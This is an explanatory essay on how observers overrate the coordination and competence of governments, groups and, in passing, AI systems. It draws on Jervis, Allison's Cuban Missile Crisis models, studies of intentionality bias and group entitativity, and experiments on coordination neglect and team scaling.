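# How people attribute coordinated competence to AI systems and to powerful institutions

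## What it means to see an actor as coordinated and competent

People who watch a government, a company or a foreign adversary from outside often judge it to be more united, deliberate and capable than it is. *Hypotheses on Misperception* (1968), a paper on international relations by the political scientist Robert Jervis, gives a standard statement of this tendency. Its Hypothesis 9 is that actors tend to see the behaviour of others as "more centralized, disciplined, and coordinated than it is". Jervis was writing about how officials misread other states, but people make the same judgement wherever they explain the conduct of something with many parts. They now make it about AI systems too, which can run in large numbers and exchange messages with one another.

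Jervis described two related errors. Observers fit too many events into one pattern, including incidents that had other causes, and they think the other side is more united and more faithful to a single policy than it is. He attributed this partly to how little outsiders know about the bargaining, misunderstandings and disobeyed instructions that shape a policy. Outsiders see only the resulting policy, and the simplest way to explain it is to think of a reason a sensible government would have wanted it. Jervis added that officials do this even though they know that no such account could explain their own policies.

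Jervis's example from Samoa shows how the error does damage. In the late 1880s the American and German governments were trying to settle a dispute over the islands while their agents there behaved provocatively. The leaders in each capital tended to assume that their own agents were obeying instructions and that the other side's actions were official policy, so each grew more suspicious of the other. Jervis used the example to support a neighbouring hypothesis, about actions that do not turn out as planned. It does not fit his explanation of Hypothesis 9 perfectly, because the leaders also overrated the discipline of their own agents. An observer's distance from the work may matter as much as which side the observer is on.

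A note in *Hypotheses on Misperception* adds two cases from outside diplomacy. In labour disputes, managers may wrongly believe that the union's international office controls the local union, while the union wrongly believes that company headquarters controls the local managers. In the US House of Representatives, Democrats and Republicans each tend to see the other party as more disciplined and united. The House case is unusually useful evidence because the parties' views contradict each other, so we know at least one is wrong without measuring party discipline.

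Jervis called his claims hypotheses. He supported this one with cases but did not count how often observers overrate or underrate coordination. Twenty years later, in *War and Misperception*, Jervis (1988) pointed out that the available cases are also skewed, because historians and political scientists study conflicts more than peaceful relations. They therefore know little about how accurately states on good terms see each other.

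### Unity, intention and capability

Psychologists call it attribution when an observer explains an actor's behaviour by the actor's traits, abilities or intentions. An observer who attributes coordinated competence to an actor believes that its parts act as one (unity), that they follow a plan (intention) and that the plan works (capability). These beliefs are logically separate, so the observer can be right about one and wrong about another.

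Observers can see an actor as more unified than it is. In 1918 Allied governments thought that Japan was preparing to act in Siberia without American consent, as long as Britain and France agreed. Their ambassadors had talked mostly with the foreign minister, Motono, who favoured that course but was in the minority. They understood Motono's intention correctly but mistook it for the government's. Jervis thought this a natural mistake, because a state gets most of its information about another state's policy from that state's foreign office.

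Early in the Second World War, someone could correctly see the bombers overhead as a single force under a single command, yet wrongly assume that every stray bomb had been ordered to fall where it did. During the first eighteen months, the Germans, and to a lesser extent the British, wanted to limit what they bombed. Those limits broke down partly because neither air force could bomb as accurately as it thought.

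British officials at the start of the same war had no doubt that Germany was hostile, but they underestimated its capability. They believed that its economy was already stretched taut, and they exaggerated how vulnerable it was.

It seems that people can judge one component accurately and still misjudge the others. The historian Ernest May argued that before 1914 governments judged their adversaries' intentions better than their capabilities. Jervis doubted that they had judged even the intentions well, and thought that before 1939 governments judged intentions worse than capabilities.

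Intention is the hardest of the three to pin down. Jervis defined a state's intention as how it feels it will act in a wide range of future situations, and he noted that this is usually not a specific, well-developed plan. An actor may not know what it will do. An observer who says an actor has a plan is therefore claiming much more than that it leans toward certain actions.

### Three ways to explain what a government did

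Outsiders may choose a rational explanation because it is the simplest, but there are others. Graham Allison (1969), in *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, explained the American blockade of Cuba in October 1962 three times, with different assumptions each time. He introduced them with a game of chess. Someone who sees only the moves will assume that one player is making them in order to win. After several games, the same person might start to suspect that a loose alliance of organisations is playing, each moving its own pieces by a fixed routine, or that several players with different aims are bargaining over every move.

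Allison called the first set of assumptions the rational policy model, though later writers usually call it the rational actor model. The analyst treats the government as one decision-maker with one set of goals, one list of options and one estimate of what each option will bring. Treating a state or other collective as one person in this way is called the unitary-actor assumption. The analyst then infers the government's goal from what it did, assuming that the action was the best means to that goal. In 1969 the US defense secretary, Melvin Laird, reasoned this way when he concluded from 200 large Soviet missiles that the Soviets wanted the ability to win by striking first. He said there was "no question about it". Under this model, the blockade of Cuba was a well-judged middle course between doing nothing and attacking, and it left the next choice to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev.

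The organizational process model starts from the departments and armed services that do the work. Each has its own routines, which leaders can start or disrupt but seldom control in detail. On 4 October 1962 American officials decided to send a U-2 spy plane over western Cuba, but the flight that found the missiles did not take place until 14 October. Much of the delay came from a quarrel between the Air Force and the CIA over whose pilots should fly, while the State Department pressed for something less risky. Routine also shaped the choice of response. American manuals classed the Soviet missiles as "mobile", so military planners insisted on extensive bombing, and the president's advisers dropped the idea of a limited strike. A closer look in the second week showed that moving and reassembling the missiles would take six days.

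In the bureaucratic politics model, government action results from bargaining among officials who hold different jobs, see different sides of a problem and have unequal power. The outcome may be one that none of them would have chosen. Allison's remark that "action does not presuppose intention" is the article's most direct challenge to the habit Jervis described.

The alternatives to treating a government as a single rational actor also have problems. Allison held that an official's position on an issue depends on the office he occupies. Jervis objected to this in his 1976 book, *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*. Don Casler and Keren Yarhi-Milo summarise his objection in a set of essays introduced by Gavin's *The Stunning Impact of Bob Jervis*: officials' posts did not predict their views on Berlin, the Korean War or Cuba, and what looks like a fight between departments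 is often a clash of values that come from elsewhere. If so, an outsider who explains a government's actions by its officials' posts should not expect to predict them much better than one who treats it as a single actor. Bendor and Hammond (1992), in *Rethinking Allison's Models*, examined the internal logic of all three models and concluded that they "require substantial reformulation". Allison described his three accounts of the blockade as generating hypotheses more than testing them, and he granted that treating a government as one rational decision-maker is useful for some purposes. The models are most useful as a list of explanations to consider before concluding that a government acted on a plan.

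### Coordination, common cause and coincidence

Allison's models all concern people inside one government, who have at least some connection with one another. Similar or well-timed behaviour can also arise among actors with no connection.

Coordination means that the parts adjust what they do to one another, or to an instruction they share. Allison gives the example of a football team, whose eleven players carry out a rehearsed play when the quarterback calls it. Actors can also behave alike without coordinating or communicating, because of a common cause such as the same training or the same news. Organisational routines can work this way. They let large numbers of ordinary people deal with case after case by responding to simple stimuli, as Allison put it, without much thought. Two clerks in different cities who have learned the same procedure will answer the same request in the same words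 without having heard of each other. Nobody arranged for their answers to match, although somebody did write the procedure.

A coincidence occurs when separate causes happen to meet, and Allison's account of why the United States did not bomb Cuba comes close to describing one. President Kennedy and most of his advisers at first wanted an air strike. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara then argued for a blockade because he feared nuclear war, and the president's brother Robert objected to a surprise attack on moral grounds. While the president was away for a day at a campaign engagement, these two joined forces with his aide Theodore Sorensen. The president was less comfortable with the style of the men who supported the air strike. The Air Force also said it could not guarantee that a limited strike would succeed. That estimate was wrong, but nobody questioned it that week. Allison called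 this a "fortuitous coincidence" and thought the strike might have gone ahead if any one of these factors had been missing. That is a judgement about events that never happened, and three advisers who join forces are coordinating in the ordinary sense. Still, an observer in Moscow who saw only the blockade would have had good reason to credit Washington with a single, carefully measured decision.

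### How to tell that someone has overestimated an actor

Anyone who says that people overestimate something is comparing those people's judgement with the truth, and so needs some access to the truth. There are three usual ways to get it.

In an experiment, the researcher sets the correct answer in advance, so nobody can dispute who was right. The psychologists Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman, whose work Jervis used, showed people playing cards they had made with the suits and colours reversed. People found these harder to recognise than ordinary cards, and at first sometimes mistook them for ordinary ones. Researchers can do something similar with judgements of unity, for instance by describing a state to some readers as a single actor and to others as a collection of people. It is harder to apply the results to real institutions. Jervis warned that states are not individuals and that one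 should apply psychological findings to organisations only with great care.

Another way is to wait for the records, or for some measure of how the actor performed. According to the published accounts, Kennedy ordered the Navy to draw the Cuban blockade much closer to the island, and the Navy obeyed under protest. Allison compared this with the reported time and place of the first boarding, 180 miles northeast of Nassau, and concluded that the destroyer must have been stationed on the Navy's original line, 500 miles out. If he was right, memoirs and histories had credited the president with more control than he had, though Allison conceded that his version was "somewhat speculative". Records are good evidence of who did what and when, but they may never settle what an actor intended. Jervis thought that a state's intentions can remain impossible to determine even when all the relevant documents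 are open, and he cited the German aims that worried British officials before 1914 as a case still in doubt.

The remaining benchmark is a forecast. In the mid-1950s, American analysts reasoned from what a rational Soviet leadership would want and predicted that it would quickly deploy large numbers of long-range bombers. Some years later, similar reasoning led to a prediction of massive deployment of intercontinental missiles. Both predictions were too high. To explain why, Allison pointed to the air force's weakness within the Soviet military and to the fact that the ground forces, whose concern was Europe, controlled the missiles until 1960. He already knew the outcome, which made explaining it easier than forecasting it. Analysts who kept to the rational model instead attributed the missile shortfall to a Soviet mistake, so they could still see the Soviet Union as a single planner, though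 a slightly less competent one.

One failed forecast proves little. If someone gives an event a 90% chance and it does not happen, the estimate may still have been sound. Checking whether someone's confidence matches results takes many forecasts. A correct forecast may also have little to do with good reasoning. Robert Vansittart, the senior official at the British Foreign Office, saw early that Hitler meant to overturn the existing order in Europe, but Jervis could not find that Vansittart had reasoned better, or from more evidence, than the colleagues who disagreed with him.

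Without any of these benchmarks, someone who says that people overestimate an actor is only offering another interpretation of the same ambiguous facts. Jervis compared officials to a person looking at a ball with one eye. A nearby golf ball and a distant basketball can produce the same image, so it would be unfair to call the wrong guess a distortion. Allison observed that an imaginative analyst can always construct a rationale for whatever a government did. A sceptic can just as easily explain the same actions as muddle, and a believer who expects secrecy can treat even missing evidence as a sign of the plan.

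People can also underestimate an actor. On 19 September 1962 the United States Intelligence Board concluded that the Soviet Union would not put offensive missiles into Cuba, and a U-2 photographed them there 25 days later. Allison considered the estimate reasonable on the information available, but it was still an underestimate. He made one himself in August 1968, when he used the Vietnam War to show how his three models generate predictions and applied all of them to the question of when, and why, North Vietnam would surrender. He admitted that he might be wrong. North Vietnam did not surrender, and its army took Saigon in April 1975.

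## Reading one mind and one plan into what a group does

An outsider who credits a government or a company with a plan has usually made two inferences. The first is that because something happened, somebody meant it to happen. The second is that this somebody is a single agent, such as "Moscow" or "the company", rather than particular people who work there. People can make either inference without the other. Someone who thinks the child next door broke a window on purpose has inferred an intention without treating a group as one agent. People can also see a crowd in a station as a single mass without supposing that it wants anything.

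### From an outcome to an intention

People infer intentions from very little. For *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (1944), the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel made a short silent film in which two triangles and a disc move around a rectangle with a side that opens like a door. They showed it to 34 students and asked them to write down what happened. Only one student described it almost entirely in geometric terms. The others wrote about living things, mostly people, and often described the large triangle as a bully. But the film is a poor test of whether people see intentions that aren't there, because Heider and Simmel animated the shapes to move as if they had aims, and "the triangle chased the disc" may just be the shortest way to describe the motion.

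Rosset (2008), in *It's no accident*, argued that adults take every action to be intentional by default, and decide that something was an accident only after further thought. Psychologists call this default the intentionality bias. In one study, participants read sentences about actions that could be deliberate or accidental, such as "He set the house on fire", and chose the interpretation that fitted best. The half who had to answer quickly judged more of the sentences to be intentional than the others did. In a later study, Rosset asked some people to judge 12 sentences as intentional or unintentional and a control group to judge them as pleasant or unpleasant. The people who had judged intention remembered more of the unintentional sentences. Rosset's explanation was that accidents take more mental work, because the reader first has to override the intentional interpretation.

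There are reasons to be careful with this result. "He set the house on fire" suggests arson more strongly than "his house caught fire" does, so a hurried reader may only be following the wording. Hughes, Sandry and Trafimow also failed to reproduce the bias in *Intentional Inferences Are Not More Likely Than Unintentional Ones* (2012). In support of the bias, Shortcogs, an online catalogue of cognitive biases, cites an experiment by Bègue, Bushman and colleagues (2010) in which people who had drunk alcohol read too much intention into ambiguous acts.

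The bias may be real, but people in these experiments corrected it when they had more time or could think more clearly. A foreign ministry has weeks to study a border incident. If its officials still conclude that the other side planned it, haste can't be the whole explanation. They may never learn that a misread order caused the incident, which is the sort of ignorance Jervis had in mind.

People who infer intention more readily also tend to believe more conspiracy theories. In two studies reported in *Intention Seekers*, Brotherton and French (2015) asked people to interpret ambiguous events and found that those who chose intentional explanations more often scored higher on conspiracy belief. Conspiracy belief was also associated with a tendency to attribute human traits to animals, machines and natural forces. Brotherton and French had expected the tendency to infer intention to explain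 this link, but it did not.

Douglas, Sutton and colleagues (2016) reported a similar pattern in *Someone Is Pulling the Strings*. Among 202 participants, those who attributed agency and intention to inanimate objects agreed with more conspiracy theories. A second study with 330 participants gave the same result after controlling for belief in the paranormal. This tendency also statistically accounted for the higher rate of conspiracy belief among less educated participants.

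All of these links are correlational. Reading intention into accidents may lead people to conspiracy theories, but believing in several conspiracies also gives people practice at seeing plans everywhere, and people may have other motives for both. A correlation with conspiracy belief also doesn't show whether a particular suspicion is wrong, since some conspiracies are real.

People are more willing to see a side effect as intentional when it is harmful. In *Intentional Action and Side Effects in Ordinary Language* (2003), Joshua Knobe told people about a company chairman who approves a new programme to make money. The chairman knows that the programme will also affect the environment and says he does not care. When the programme harmed the environment, 82% said that he had harmed it intentionally, but when it helped the environment, only 23% said that he had helped it intentionally, although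 his attitude was the same in both stories. Michael and Szigeti (2019), in *The Group Knobe Effect*, ran similar experiments with groups in place of the chairman and found the same asymmetry in how people ascribed intentions to them.

This affects how outsiders judge an adversary, because they hear mostly about the harm it does. Suppose a country restricts exports of a metal to protect its own factories, and a foreign factory has to close. People in that factory's town will easily believe that the country meant to close it. They would be less likely to think the country had planned the effect if the restriction had brought the town more work.

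### Judging terrorists by what their attacks do

The political scientist Max Abrahms based an argument about terrorism on this kind of inference. In *Why Terrorism Does Not Work* (2006), he studied 28 groups that the US State Department had listed as foreign terrorist organisations. By his count, they achieved about 7% of the 42 policy objectives he examined. Groups that mainly attacked civilians did worse than those that mainly attacked military targets.

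Abrahms explained the difference with correspondent inference theory, which the psychologists Edward Jones and Keith Davis proposed in 1965. According to this theory, observers infer what someone wants from the effects of their actions. When an attack kills civilians and spreads fear, the audience concludes that the attackers want to kill civilians and destroy the society, whatever they have actually demanded. A government that believes this sees no point in concessions because it thinks none would satisfy the attackers.

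One of Abrahms's cases was the American reaction to the attacks of 11 September 2001. Osama bin Laden had complained for years about specific American policies, including stationing troops in Saudi Arabia and supporting Israel. Many Americans, including President George W. Bush, concluded instead that al-Qaeda was attacking their freedoms and way of life. Abrahms drew similar conclusions from Russian reactions to the apartment bombings of 1999 and Israeli reactions to the first Palestinian uprising.

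William Rose and Rysia Murphy replied in 2007 with *Does Terrorism Ever Work?*, about the bombing of commuter trains in Madrid on 11 March 2004. Three days after the bombing, Spain's governing party lost an election, and the new Socialist government withdrew Spanish troops from Iraq. Rose and Murphy counted this as a success for the attackers. Abrahms answered that Madrid was an exception. The case is also hard to interpret because the Socialists had promised the withdrawal before the bombing, and voters were angry that the government had blamed the Basque group ETA. Still, many Spaniards connected the attack with the war in Iraq and did not conclude that the bombers' only aim was to destroy Spain. So people do not always infer the most extreme aim from an attack's worst effects.

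The 7% figure may also reflect the weakness of the groups. Weak groups may attack civilians because they can't reach soldiers, and they would probably fail anyway. The comparison between kinds of target is therefore consistent with Abrahms's psychological explanation but doesn't prove it. The three cases are better evidence because they let him compare what a group demanded with what its audience believed it wanted. Even in these cases, a group's public demands may not be its real aims. Some organisations do want to destroy the state they attack, and an audience that believes this about them is correct.

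### From many people to one agent

Abrahms's audiences argued about what al-Qaeda wanted but assumed that it could want something. People seem to make this assumption easily. Bloom and Veres (1999), in *The Perceived Intentionality of Groups*, remade Heider and Simmel's film with clusters of small shapes in place of the single ones. When the clusters moved in a structured way, viewers described them in terms of purposes much as they described single shapes. Bloom and Veres also made control versions without this structured movement, to check that viewers were responding to the movement and not just to the presence of several shapes.

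People do distinguish between kinds of group. In *How People Explain Actions Performed by Groups and Individuals*, O'Laughlin and Malle (2002) compared explanations of groups that act jointly with explanations of people who do the same thing separately. Participants tended to explain joint action by giving the group's reasons, as they would for one person, but turned more to background causes such as upbringing or circumstances when people acted separately. This distinction is sensible, and it suggests that much of the difficulty is in deciding which kind of group one is looking at.

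Entitativity is the degree to which people perceive a collection of individuals as a single entity. The psychologist Donald Campbell introduced the term in 1958. Drawing on how the eye groups dots on a page, he argued that we see people as a unit when they are close together, resemble one another, and share a common fate, so that what happens to one happens to all. Lickel, Hamilton and colleagues (2000), in *Varieties of Groups and the Perception of Group Entitativity*, asked students to rate 40 groups, from families and sports teams to people waiting at a bus stop. How much the members seemed to interact predicted perceived entitativity better than anything else the researchers measured.

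Interaction is a reasonable cue, since people who deal with one another can coordinate. But outsiders rarely see the interactions inside a foreign ministry or a company, so they rely more on the other cues. Similarity is a poor cue because it can come from a common cause, as it did with the two clerks who had learned the same procedure.

Once people see a group as a unit, they pay less attention to differences between its members, according to *Lost in the crowd*, a paper on how group membership affects the minds people see in a group's members. They also generalise more from a past experience with a single member and are more confident in the judgement they reach. These tendencies may have contributed to the Allied mistake about Japan in 1918, though nobody measured how united Japan seemed to the ambassadors.

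Waytz and Young (2012), in *The Group-Member Mind Trade-Off*, found that the more mind (the ability to think, intend and plan) people attributed to a group, the less they attributed to its individual members. People also judged groups they credited with more mind to be more cohesive and more responsible for what they did collectively. The trade-off is not logically necessary, since an orchestra can play as one while every musician in it thinks hard.

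The trade-off may come from where people direct their attention. Cooley, Payne and colleagues (2017), in *The paradox of group mind*, suggested that people see more mind in whichever they focus on, the group as a whole or its members. They shifted the focus with small changes in wording. Participants saw more mind in "people in a group" than in "a group of people", and felt more sympathy as a result. Garinther (2021), in *Framing Effects in Persuasive Messaging*, repeated modified versions of two of the studies with university students instead of online workers and got largely consistent results.

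If attention is the explanation, the belief that a government has a mind of its own is less fixed than it looks, because describing the government differently can weaken that belief. Attention may also explain why outsiders overlook internal dissent. Someone thinking about what "the ministry" wants is not thinking about the official who argued against the policy. The experiments did not test this, since participants rated minds and did not estimate how much a group's members disagreed.

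### Naming a country as the actor

Politicians and journalists often choose between such descriptions. In February 2022, President Biden said that President Putin had chosen a premeditated war. That September, he said that Russia was violating international law. Mary Beth Altier and John Kane quote both statements in an article for an LSE blog on American politics. The article summarises their research on what they call unitary actor framing, which puts the unitary-actor assumption into words.

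Politicians from both parties spoke of adversary states in this way. They did so in 64% of all mentions in State of the Union addresses and presidential debates between 1990 and 2018.

Altier and Kane (2023), in *Framing States*, ran three survey experiments with several thousand American adults. Some respondents read about an adversary described as a single actor, while others read about the same kind of state described as more divided. Altier and Kane expected the single-actor wording to make the state seem more united, and its people therefore more complicit in what their government did, which would make respondents readier to accept policies that hurt the whole population. As predicted, respondents who read the single-actor descriptions were significantly more willing to support broad economic sanctions and indiscriminate military strikes, and the more united a state seemed to respondents,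 the more willing they were to punish it. Altier and Kane describe the effect as sizeable and consistent across the experiments.

These are the most direct tests of whether calling a state a single actor makes people treat it as one. It is less clear what the respondents got wrong. Altier and Kane compared the single-actor wording with an account of a divided country, so part of the difference may come from respondents who learned about the divisions and reasonably took them into account. Learning that many people in a country oppose its government is a good reason not to want to bomb the country. The experiments show that people act on what they hear about a state's unity, but not that they overestimate unity when nobody tells them anything about it.

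Either of two psychological processes could have made sanctions easier to accept. Respondents may have thought the population shared the blame, as Altier and Kane proposed. Or they may have seen less mind in the individuals who made up a united country and so felt less sympathy for them, as the work of Cooley and colleagues would suggest.

*The Nation or The Leader* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested a smaller change of wording, comparing headlines such as "Russia invades Ukraine" with "Putin invades Ukraine" and measuring what readers thought of the Russian people. Its five studies did not measure how united Russia seemed, so they are only indirect evidence about perceived unity, but they give a good idea of how large such effects are.

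In one experiment, 301 Americans read six headlines that differed only in whether they named Russia or Putin, then rated the Russian people from −4 to +4. The average was −2.17 after the Russia headlines and −1.60 after the Putin headlines. The difference was about a quarter of a standard deviation, which psychologists usually call small. Wang and colleagues found an effect in the same direction among 300 Chinese participants, whose opinion of Americans fell further when a headline about military aid to Ukraine named the US than when it named Biden.

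They also looked at 149,099 replies to news posts on Twitter. Negative replies about Russians made up 1.34% of replies to posts that named Russia and 0.69% of replies to posts that named Putin. People chose which posts to answer, and the posts differed in other ways, so this comparison can't show that the wording caused the difference.

People who saw only one version of the headlines rated it about equally true whether it named Russia or Putin. Other participants, who saw the two versions side by side, thought the Putin version was more accurate, and their opinion of Russians was no worse than that of people who had read only about Putin. In another experiment, with 602 participants, Wang and colleagues asked some people for their opinion of Putin before their opinion of Russians. Among those who had read the Russia headlines, the average rating of Russians, on a scale from −3 to +3, was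 −0.41 when they were asked about Putin first and −1.75 when they weren't. Among people asked about Putin first, the headlines' wording made no significant difference to their rating of Russians.

It seems that many readers knew the leader was mainly responsible but did not use that knowledge until reminded of it. Wang and colleagues also considered another explanation, that readers of the Russia headlines took "Russians" to include Putin. If so, a question about Putin might have improved the rating of Russians just by leading readers to exclude him from the group. Apart from that possibility, the results resemble Jervis's remark that officials explain a foreign government's policy in a way they know would never explain their own.

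Naming the leader is only a partial remedy. It separates the government from the population, which matters when deciding whom to punish. But "Putin invades Ukraine" still describes the work of a large army and bureaucracy as the act of one man, and Wang and colleagues note that, taken literally, it may be the less accurate headline. It also leaves out the departments, routines and bargaining that Allison described.

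### When a group does act as one

Most researchers in this field did not measure how united any real group was, and many could not have. Rosset's sentences had no correct answer. Waytz and Young recorded how much mind people attributed to groups, and Altier and Kane recorded how people responded to descriptions of states. These experiments show that people tend to infer intention or unity from certain cues, which leads to correct conclusions wherever the cues are reliable.

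The philosopher Luke Roelofs points out that explaining behaviour by beliefs and desires is so useful for individuals that it would be a great gain if it worked for collectives too. He warns that where it does not fit, it leaves us with unproductive metaphors. A chain of command helps the explanation fit, because it passes one person's decision to many others who have agreed to carry it out or have no choice. A shared goal that members can check their work against also helps. A football crowd leaving the stadium has neither, though it may look as much like a unit as the team did.

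Armies are the clearest example. In the winter of 2021–22, Russia gathered more than 100,000 troops near Ukraine. American officials, who had secret intelligence as well as satellite pictures, concluded that the Russian leadership planned to invade. Some European governments and many Ukrainians doubted it, but the Americans were right to see one plan behind the movements of many units.

Russia's plan to invade Ukraine did not require the people who carried it out to share it, or even to know of it. In *Preliminary Lessons in Conventional Warfighting from Russia's Invasion of Ukraine* (2022), Zabrodskyi, Watling and colleagues reported that some senior officers on the Russian General Staff learned of the planned invasion only days beforehand, and that tactical units received their orders only hours before. An observer who interviewed those soldiers a week earlier would have found no sign of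 a common intention and might have concluded that none existed. The habit of attending to the group and ignoring its members' minds would have worked better for predicting the invasion.

It would have worked less well for predicting what happened next. Some American officials who had foreseen the invasion also reportedly warned that Kyiv could fall within days. Because the plan had been kept secret, many Russian units had little time to prepare. Russian columns north of the city stalled for lack of fuel and coordination.

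## Overlooking how hard coordination is

The American officials who expected Kyiv to fall within days may have been wrong for several reasons, including how hard the Ukrainians fought. People overrate large organisations partly because they count the parts and give little thought to how hard it is to coordinate them. An army can have enough fuel for every tank, for example, and still leave some stranded because it fails to get the fuel to them.

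### Dividing the work and fitting it together

Heath and Staudenmayer (2000), in *Coordination neglect*, argued that organisations often fail because of people's everyday theories about how to organise. An organisation has to divide a task into components and then integrate them, but people attend mostly to the division ("partition focus"). People also concentrate on single components of a closely connected system, for example by investing in highly specialised ones, and think less about how each will work with the rest ("component focus"). Heath and Staudenmayer called the overall tendency coordination neglect.

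Integration depends on people continuing to talk to one another, and Heath and Staudenmayer thought people talk too little. They blamed the "curse of knowledge," in which people who know something find it hard to imagine not knowing it and so leave out what a colleague needs to hear. Specialists have even more trouble because they also have to translate for people in other fields.

Suppose a health ministry plans a vaccination campaign. It buys vaccine from one company and refrigerators from another, and regional offices hire the nurses. Even if everyone does their own job well, the campaign will fail if the refrigerators arrive a week after the vaccine. People who hear about the plan will probably ask whether the vaccine works and whether there are enough nurses, but fewer will ask who tells the two companies about each other's delivery dates.

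Economists may have the same habit. Foss (2010), in *Coordination Problems in the Theory of the Firm*, complained that many textbooks name coordination and motivation as the two basic problems of economic organisation but then give 95% of their space to motivation. The figure is probably a rough estimate. Outsiders do much the same when they argue about what a government wants and assume it can organise itself to get it.

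### Larger teams and the labour they need

The difficulty of coordinating a group grows faster than the group itself. A group of n people contains n(n−1)/2 pairs who may need to communicate, so four people make six pairs and 12 people make 66. This is an upper limit because most groups don't need every pair to talk.

Psychologists use the term process loss for the gap between what a group could achieve and what it does achieve. Poor coordination is one cause. People may also make less effort when they share a task, and larger groups have more opportunities for conflict.

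Staats, Milkman and Fox (2012), in *The team scaling fallacy*, knew of no published test of coordination neglect, so they ran two experiments with Lego. In one, 34 teams of two business students and 33 teams of four had to copy a human figure made of 50 pieces. They could plan for up to half an hour, but only one member at a time could look at the model. The researchers measured labour in person-minutes, so three people working for ten minutes counted as 30. They then asked 178 students at another university to estimate the average labour for either the two-person or the four-person teams, and paid them more for closer estimates.

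In the other experiment, 80 students built a 188-piece set, again in teams of two or four. This time the builders themselves, before they knew which team they would join, estimated the labour for both sizes. So did 197 outsiders. These were the averages, in person-minutes:

| Task and estimators | Two people, actual | Two people, estimated | Four people, actual | Four people, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
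| 50 pieces, outsiders | 36.3 | 22.9 | 52.6 | 30.1 |
| 188 pieces, outsiders | 72.4 | 50.0 | 111.5 | 47.1 |
| 188 pieces, builders | 72.4 | 34.1 | 111.5 | 42.8 |

Every average estimate was too low, and the error was larger for larger teams. Staats and colleagues call this pattern the team scaling fallacy. The 50-piece figure is weak evidence for it because the outsiders allowed for much of the effect. They expected four people to need about 1.3 times as much labour as two, and the true ratio was about 1.45. The 188-piece set gives clearer evidence. Teams of four used 1.54 times as much labour as teams of two, but 84% of the outsiders and 75% of the builders gave a lower ratio. On average, the outsiders expected teams of both sizes to use almost the same amount of labour.

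When Staats and colleagues asked the outsiders to explain their estimates, 54% mentioned an advantage of having more people and 38% mentioned a disadvantage. Those who mentioned advantages tended to adjust their estimates less for team size. Heath and Staudenmayer's account predicts this pattern, although it is only a correlation.

Teams of four still finished the 188-piece set sooner than teams of two, averaging about 28 minutes compared with about 36. A large organisation is less efficient because of process loss, but it can still do things that a small one can't. Someone who expects a ministry of 10,000 people to achieve more than a ministry of 100 is probably right, but would be wrong to expect a hundred times as much.

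Professionals did much better than the students. Staats and colleagues studied 1,118 projects at a software company whose sales staff estimated the labour in advance. The median team had 12 people and the largest had 151. The labour overrun rose by about 3.5 percentage points for about every 18 extra people on a team. But the median project needed 3.9% less labour than estimated, so the estimates were, if anything, slightly too cautious. The sales staff had training and regular feedback, and the company lost money when they were wrong.

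Even the small error that remained is hard to interpret. The sales staff did not know exactly how many engineers would join each project, so the error may have come more from missing information about team size than from neglecting it. Managers may also have added people to projects that were already late. Staats and colleagues got similar results when they counted only the people on a project at its halfway point, which makes late additions a less likely explanation.

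### Blaming the leader for the size of the group

People who overlook coordination may also misjudge why a group succeeded or failed. Economists study this with a game in which each player secretly picks a whole number from 1 to 7. Each player's payoff depends on their own number and the lowest number anyone picked. In the version in *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* (Weber, 2006), everyone earns 90 cents if they all pick 7. If one person picks 1, that person earns 30 cents and everyone who picked 7 loses 30 cents.

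Nobody gains by cheating in this game, because 7 is the best choice for each player as long as everyone else picks it. But each player has to trust all the others. If each independently picks 7 with probability 0.9, the probability that everyone does is 0.81 for two players but 0.23 for 14. Players who expect this pick lower numbers to protect themselves, which makes it even less likely that everyone picks 7. Weber compiled results from earlier experiments and found that by the fifth round, both players were picking 7 in 86% of 37 pairs, while at least one person was picking 1 in all seven groups of 14 to 16 people.

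In *The Illusion of Leadership* (2001), Weber, Camerer, Rottenstreich and Knez used the fact that small groups coordinate more easily than large ones to test how people judge leaders. After two or three rounds, they randomly picked one participant in each group to give a speech urging the others to make the efficient choice. As the researchers had predicted, the small groups succeeded and the large groups failed. Because the leaders were chosen at random, differences in ability were unlikely to explain this pattern, but participants still credited small-group leaders for success and blamed large-group leaders for failure. In a second experiment, participants in large groups voted more often to replace their leader, even though this cost them a little money.

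People who have played only in a large group have no small group for comparison, so it is understandable that they mistakenly blame the leader. An observer who overlooks group size will overrate the head of a small intelligence unit that succeeds and underrate a minister whose large programme fails. The illusion of leadership therefore leads people to overrate competence mainly when they look at a success.

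### Forgetting that other people have the same idea

Coordination can also fail when people have no leader and no way to communicate. In *Perspective neglect*, Williams, Lieberman and Amir (2021) asked 422 adults to choose one of four times to visit a busy bank, with the goal of avoiding the crowd. Among those given no advice, about half chose 9:00 a.m. and 31% chose 2:30 p.m., which a separate group had rated the least busy time. Among those reminded to think about when other people would go, and why, 56% chose 2:30.

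Williams and colleagues then tested two reminders on another 304 people. Asking them to think about what other customers might be planning raised the share who chose 2:30 from 36% to 55%. Asking them to think only about when the bank would be congested raised it to 42%, which was not a significant change. The difference between the two reminders was only marginally significant, so it is less certain that people need to think about others' reasons in particular.

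The evidence is also weaker where something real was at stake. In an experiment with 100 students who were competing for time slots in a paid study, the reminder raised the average chance of getting the chosen slot from 36% to 45%. Williams and colleagues reported this as highly significant, but they gave standard errors of about five percentage points for each figure, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

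The bank customers apparently knew enough to choose well but didn't use that knowledge until someone reminded them. The readers who blamed Russians less once they had thought about Putin behaved similarly. But when the difficulty was obvious, people allowed for it without help. Hardly anyone planned a beach trip for Friday 4 July, a national holiday, with or without a reminder. For an ordinary Friday a week later, when most people would be at work, the reminder raised the share planning a trip from 20% to 35%.

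These experiments bear on governments only indirectly, because they concern people's own choices and no organisation was trying to coordinate the customers. Someone who imagines a ministry's plan may picture it as the minister sees it and forget the hundreds of officials who have to carry it out, each with other work to do. That would be perspective neglect about somebody else's organisation, which Williams and colleagues did not test.

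### Plans in which every part has to work

However well people communicate, a plan can fail because one part breaks. If a plan needs all n of its parts to work, and each works independently with probability p, the plan succeeds with probability pⁿ. When p is 0.99, that probability is 0.61 for a plan with 50 parts and 0.13 for one with 200. The same formula applies to a secret that many people must keep, and to a job in which a series of AI agents must each get a step right.

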